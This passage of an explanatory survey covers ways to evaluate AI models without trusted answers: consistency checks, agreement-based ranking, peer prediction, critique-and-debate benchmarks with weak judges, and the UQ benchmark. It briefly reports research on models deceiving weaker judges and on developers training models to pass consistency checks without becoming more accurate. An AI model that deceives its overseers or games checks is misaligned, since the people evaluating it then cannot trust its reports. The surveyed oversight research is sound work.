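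Experiments can check predictions and designs that no program can. Suppose a model designs a protein that should attach to a virus. Laboratory staff have to produce the protein, purify it and measure whether it binds, which can take weeks and costs money for each design. If it binds, the design works under those conditions, though it may still be useless as a medicine. If the test detects no binding, the design may be wrong, or the cells used to produce the protein may have made too little of it.

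Evaluators can avoid the delay by using completed experiments. The test in which fifteen practitioners predicted the better of two web pages used real experiments of this kind. However, a model's training data may include descriptions of old experiments.

A verifier can check a computer program by timing it. In one approach that Epoch AI allows, a model's program must factor very large numbers within a time limit that experts think no known method could meet. The verifier multiplies the factors to confirm them and measures the time. Success would be strong evidence of a breakthrough, though not proof of a faster method in general. The contest to speed up the training of a small language model, which METR used for its expenditure horizon, also measures performance directly.

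A measurement can also fail to show an improvement that has been proved. OpenAI's October results included a method of multiplying matrices whose number of steps grows as n^2.25, where n is the number of rows, compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. But according to a summary quoted by thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The proof is about what happens as n grows without limit. If the new method took 10¹² × n^2.25 steps (an invented figure), it would need fewer steps than the school method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. No computer could store matrices that large, so timing the two methods would show no improvement even though the theorem is correct.

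### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it covers | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What a failure can mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier for an object | Problems whose solution is a specific object | The object meets the programmed conditions | Writing and testing the program | The model missed it, no such object exists, or the verifier is faulty |
| Numerical match | Exact formulas for known quantities | The formula is very probably right | Calculating a precise reference value and screening out shortcuts | The formula is wrong, or none of the permitted kind exists |
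| Lean proof | Anything Lean's library can express | The formal statement is true, given the permitted axioms | Writing the statement and formalising the proof | The model found no proof, or couldn't formalise it within the budget |
| Later event | Predictions with a date and a clear outcome | What happened in that case | Waiting, and collecting many cases | A poor forecast or an unlikely outcome |
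| Laboratory test | Physical predictions and designs | The effect occurs under the test conditions | Staff, materials and time | A poor design or a failed experiment |
| Timed run | Programs | The program's speed on the inputs and machine used | Computing | A slow program, or inputs too small for its advantage to appear |

Lean gives the strongest guarantee and covers far more of mathematics than verifiers for single objects do. But Bloom thinks both kinds of benchmark are useful, because a model can show mathematical ability by producing an object without writing a formal proof. Neither can replace testing a protein by experiment or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

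The checks also differ in whether anyone could tell that a benchmark is saturated. If between 10% and 40% of Epoch AI's 50 open problems have no checkable solution, the maximum score is between 30 and 45, and a model that had solved 35 might have anywhere from none to ten left to solve. Litt accepts that nobody will ever know when that benchmark is saturated. On FrontierMath Erdős, the maximum should be close to 66 or all 68 of the conjectures, even if many are false. It is slightly uncertain because three of the conjectures concern the same unknown number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match, and Lean's axioms might not determine that number.

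## Can models be compared with no trusted answers at all?

Some questions have no reference answer, no conditions a verifier could check and no later outcome that would settle them. For these questions, an evaluator has only the models' own responses. Researchers have tried several ways of using those responses to compare models, and each depends on an assumption that may fail on the hardest questions.

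### Checking answers against one another

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, even if nobody knows the right probabilities. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for sets of questions whose correct answers must obey some rule, and check whether the model's answers obey it.

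They began with chess, where programs already play far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at zero because White could now force checkmate.

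Language models broke the rules far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
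| Sports records never get worse, and running totals never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when given a worse criminal record for the same suspect.

A violation proves that something is wrong, but a model can avoid violations without giving good answers. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the first, second and fourth rules in the table perfectly. A chess program that rates every position as a draw would pass all the chess tests. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model shouldn't be trusted just because it passes such checks.

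Consistency could still be useful for ranking if better forecasters also tend to be more consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions whose outcomes were already known. They measure inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit in their simulated market is

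V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, V is 0.01. For 89% and 1%, it is almost six times as large, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points, because the same gap matters more when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

Some of the ten checks had correlations above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while others gave little information. One of the best compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The forecaster who always answers 50% fails this check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

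However, the correlation doesn't mean that consistency makes forecasts better. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. If developers trained models to pass the checks, a good result might no longer be evidence of accuracy. The researchers have released 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Evaluators can use these now and compare the results with the outcomes later.

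### Treating agreement as evidence

Agreement between models assumes more than consistency does, but it gives every model a score. Suppose a model and a reference model answer questions with four options. The model is right with probability a and the reference with probability r, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They give the same answer with probability

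ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)/3.

Agreement with the reference rises with the model's accuracy, a, as long as the reference's accuracy, r, is above 25%, so even a poor reference can rank better models higher. If the reference is right only 40% of the time, a model with 80% accuracy agrees with it on 36% of questions and a model with 60% accuracy on 32%. The better model still leads, but by four points instead of 20.

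Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, prove a general version of this result. Agreement with a reference model ranks other models correctly if the reference does better than guessing, its answers are independent of the other models' answers, and there are infinitely many questions. Real models don't meet the independence condition, so the researchers developed an algorithm called PEEM to reduce the problem. Every model starts as a reference with equal weight. PEEM scores each model by its average agreement with the references, gives more weight to those with high scores, and repeats this until the weights settle. It then drops the reference with the lowest weight and starts again. It stops when dropping another would lower the average score.

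On MATH, PEEM's scores for 16 models had an average rank correlation of 0.989 with their real accuracy, compared with 0.938 for plain average agreement. But the models' accuracy on the precalculus questions ranged from 0.9% to 40%, and models that differ so much are easier to rank than the closely matched ones at the top of a leaderboard. PEEM also needs answers that can be compared directly, so it doesn't suit open-ended writing.

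The independence condition matters most when the best model is in a minority. Suppose five models answer 100 questions. One is right every time. The other four are right on 60 questions and all give the same wrong answer on the other 40, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty source. Each of these four agrees with the other three on every question and with the best model on 60, so its average agreement is 90%. The best model's average is only 60%, so it comes last, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that. PEEM would make matters worse by giving the best model the lowest weight and dropping it as a reference first.

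The studies of correlated mistakes found that models share many of their errors. Yuan and colleagues also found that models from the same family agreed more often than their accuracy justified. They recommend questions of moderate difficulty, because models that mostly fail tend to agree for the wrong reasons. A question that is too hard for people can be moderately difficult for models, but it is hard to be sure which questions are without an answer key.

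Agreement and accuracy matched even more closely in a test with images. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on which way the symbols on eye charts point. Agreement with the majority answer correlated with real accuracy at 0.998. One model agreed with the majority on 67.7% of symbols and was correct on 64.1%. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", which makes both the majority and the accuracy figures look good on a chart where every symbol points right. If every symbol pointed left, the same tendency could make the majority wrong, and scoring by agreement would then penalize a model that read the chart correctly.

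### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, don't require answers to match. They use peer prediction, a method economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely model 2 was to give the answer it gave, first without seeing model 1's answer and then after seeing it. Model 1 earns

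ln P(answer 2, given answer 1) − ln P(answer 2).

If the estimate rises from 25% to 50%, model 1 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Its score is zero if its answer leaves the prediction unchanged and negative if its answer makes the prediction worse. A model that can solve a problem can often predict where weaker models will go wrong, so in principle a correct answer can score well even if no other model gives it.

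Qiu and colleagues show that, if everyone involved starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no participant gains by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If their beliefs differ, this is still approximately true with enough participants and experts. In their experiments, a model judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

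This protects against a model that knows the answer and hides it, but not against an honest mistake that most of the models share. If four models believe the same false claim, each model's answer predicts the others very well.

### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Criticism can help a minority model, because one good objection can defeat an answer that every other model gives. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, base a whole method on this. They designed it for what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which at least one of these conditions holds:

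- People can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- People have no trusted reference answers and can't practically verify the ones that models propose.
- People can't judge a whole answer.
- People can't label questions by difficulty, because they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

Even without trusted answers, a person may be able to check a claim that a particular step is wrong. Suppose a 50-page proof depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, but a critic points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, without understanding the rest of the proof. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness, and they count an answer as correct if no critic produces a witness that holds up. The method therefore suits mathematics and programming,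 where errors can often be shown this way, much better than history or ethics.

The first stage tests the question. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and answers it, and every other model can object to either. If any objection is upheld, the question is dropped. This stops the benchmarker from winning with questions that are impossible or that it can't answer itself.

In the second stage, another model tries to answer the question, and loses if it gives up. If it answers, it wins if the benchmarker accepts the answer. The benchmarker can instead object that the answer contains an error, or that it leaves out too much for anyone to check it in a reasonable time. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and a panel of the remaining models votes on it. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides.

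A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings, then estimates how good each model is in both roles. The probability that an answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)),

where β is the answering model's strength, α is the benchmarker's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the benchmarker's average one. If β is 1 and both α and δ are 0, the answer wins 73% of the time. If the question is unusually hard, with δ = 2, this falls to 27%. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty, because the estimates come from the results.

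### Eight models and 90 hours of human work

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models attempted each question, which gave 2,464 pairs of question and answering model. After the first stage, 1,897 pairs remained. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only eight of the 44 areas, even with five attempts at each, while the four strongest models did so in all 44.

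The answering models won 1,226 of the 1,897 contests and the benchmarkers won 671. People with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes. They decided 61 claims in the main experiment and 125 in earlier trials, so each decision took between half an hour and an hour and a half on average, depending on which claims the 90 hours cover. Checking one claimed error is still slow, though it takes less work than refereeing a whole proof.

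The ratings for answering had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions from 2025. However, the eight models fall into two groups, four strong and four much weaker. If the competitions put the same four models on top, a ranking with the weaker four in the correct order and the strongest four in random order would have an average correlation of 0.88. The results therefore show that the method can tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but not that it can rank the best models, which is what evaluators would need it for.

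The ratings also correctly predicted the winner in 92% of the contests left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. This shows that the ratings are stable, but they could still be wrong.

### Can an outmatched judge settle the disputes?

If models become much better than people at mathematics, human judges will understand less of the mathematics in a dispute than the models do. Marro and colleagues tried to simulate this by replacing the human judges with weak models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The resulting rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher, and the researchers conclude that judging is easier than answering.

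But the replacement judges had little chance to change the rankings, because only 44 disputes about answers, about 2% of the 1,897 contests, had reached a human judge. The other results came from benchmarkers who accepted an answer, models that gave up, and unanimous panels that usually included several strong models.

One published case also shows how a weak judge can fail. An answer gave the correct formula for one measure of a mathematical operator's size but called it by the name of another. The two measures give different results, such as 5 and 7 for an operator with the values 3 and 4. The answering model admitted the mistake during the debate, and the other judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 ruled in favour of the answer, apparently because the model had admitted its mistake so readily. A person judging much stronger models would have a harder task, because a model could defend a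 wrong answer with an argument that the person can't follow.

An answer that survives criticism may also be wrong. In the second stage, the benchmarker is the only critic, and it raised no objection to 1,201 of the 1,226 winning answers. No judge looked at those answers. If the benchmarker shares the answering model's mistake, or is too weak to notice it, the answer counts as correct. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that correctness, as they define it, depends on the critics, the judges and the time available, so a better critic could overturn today's results. They didn't measure how often the accepted answers were wrong, although experts could have estimated this by checking a random sample.

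### Helping a weak judge choose between two stronger models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied weak judges directly in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. From GPQA, *Humanity's Last Exam* and a third benchmark, they collected 620 questions where two strong models disagreed and one of them matched the answer key. A much weaker model then chose the final answer. In a standard debate, each strong model has to defend its first answer to the end. In the researchers' alternative, the two models look for the exact point on which they differ, and either can change its answer.

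| What the weak judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which either model could change its mind | 62.1% |

The debates didn't help the judges choose, since one of the two models was always right and picking at random would give 50%. The discussions did help, but mainly because the strong models settled on an answer themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge in the study's detailed analysis almost always accepted their answer.

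The judge therefore offers little protection when both models settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. These traps were common for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Judges were right on only about 38% of questions after the models' discussions, compared with about 57% when they read separate arguments. In each pair, one model was better than the other on every benchmark. A judge that always followed the better model would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than judges were after the discussions.

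### Questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that no person had answered. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Automatic rules kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted views and votes. Language models then removed any that seemed unclear, easy or impossible to settle, which left 7,685. Human reviewers selected 500 of these. Most are about mathematics and science, but some ask for the title of a half-remembered science fiction story.

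UQ uses language models to screen answers before people see them. These validators first reconstruct the question from the answer alone and compare it with the real question. They then look for factual and logical errors, and then judge whether the answer is correct. Each check runs three times, and an answer must pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested the validators on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, checking their verdicts against its answer key, which has errors. Only 40% of the answers accepted by the strictest combination were correct, and it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. Weaker validators favoured models from their own company, and four different models ranked first depending on the validator. The researchers therefore advise against using validators alone to rank models.

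Screening works even less well when correct answers are rarer. The main validator uses OpenAI's o3, and its published rates imply that it accepted 22 of 64 correct answers and 49 of about 430 wrong ones. If a model answered only ten of UQ's 500 questions correctly, a validator with the same error rates would accept about three correct answers and 56 wrong ones.

The results on UQ itself were close to this. The table shows how many of each model's answers passed the validator, and how many of the passing answers had been confirmed by people by September 2025.

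| Model | Passed the validator (of 500) | Checked by people | Confirmed correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one model's answer passed the validator on 144 questions. People checked 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to ten. The true share may be a little higher, because reviewers can often reject a wrong answer faster than they can confirm a right one. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the validator could not look up. Three times as many answers from o3-pro passed the validator as from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people had confirmed only four from o3-pro and three from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

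Those ten answers were useful to the people who had asked the questions, unlike correct answers to exam questions. But experts and the original askers, not the validators, confirmed the answers by reading them.

### What a few trusted answers add

More model judgements can't make up for a lack of trusted answers if the judgements share a bias. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate each model judge's reliability together with the quality of the models it compares, which gives unreliable judges less weight. This brought their rankings closer to human preferences. They warn that if a method wrongly treats all judges as equally reliable, more data can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

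Asking the same model repeatedly has a similar problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that treating the repeated verdicts as independent makes the estimated error rates too low. Whether label-free estimates work depends on how much more often the model accepts good items than bad ones. If that gap is below about 20 percentage points, verdicts on single items are unreliable. If the model accepts bad items more often than good ones, the estimated ranking is reversed, and the verdicts alone don't reveal this. The paper therefore recommends first checking the gap on a small set of items with known answers.

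Models' own judgments can also make a small set of trusted answers more useful. In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Zhang (2026) marks a model on 50 questions with known answers and has it choose between pairs of responses that other models wrote to the same questions. These choices give some information about whether the model can answer a question correctly, so the method uses them to reduce the effect of chance in the 50 marks.

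For ten models on GPQA Diamond, ordinary scores on 50 questions differed from full-benchmark scores by an average of 5.2 points, while adjusted scores differed by an average of 2.3. The ordinary scores ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 first with 94%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The adjustment lowered DeepSeek's score to 88.8% and correctly ranked Gemini first. It still ranked DeepSeek above GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the full benchmark.
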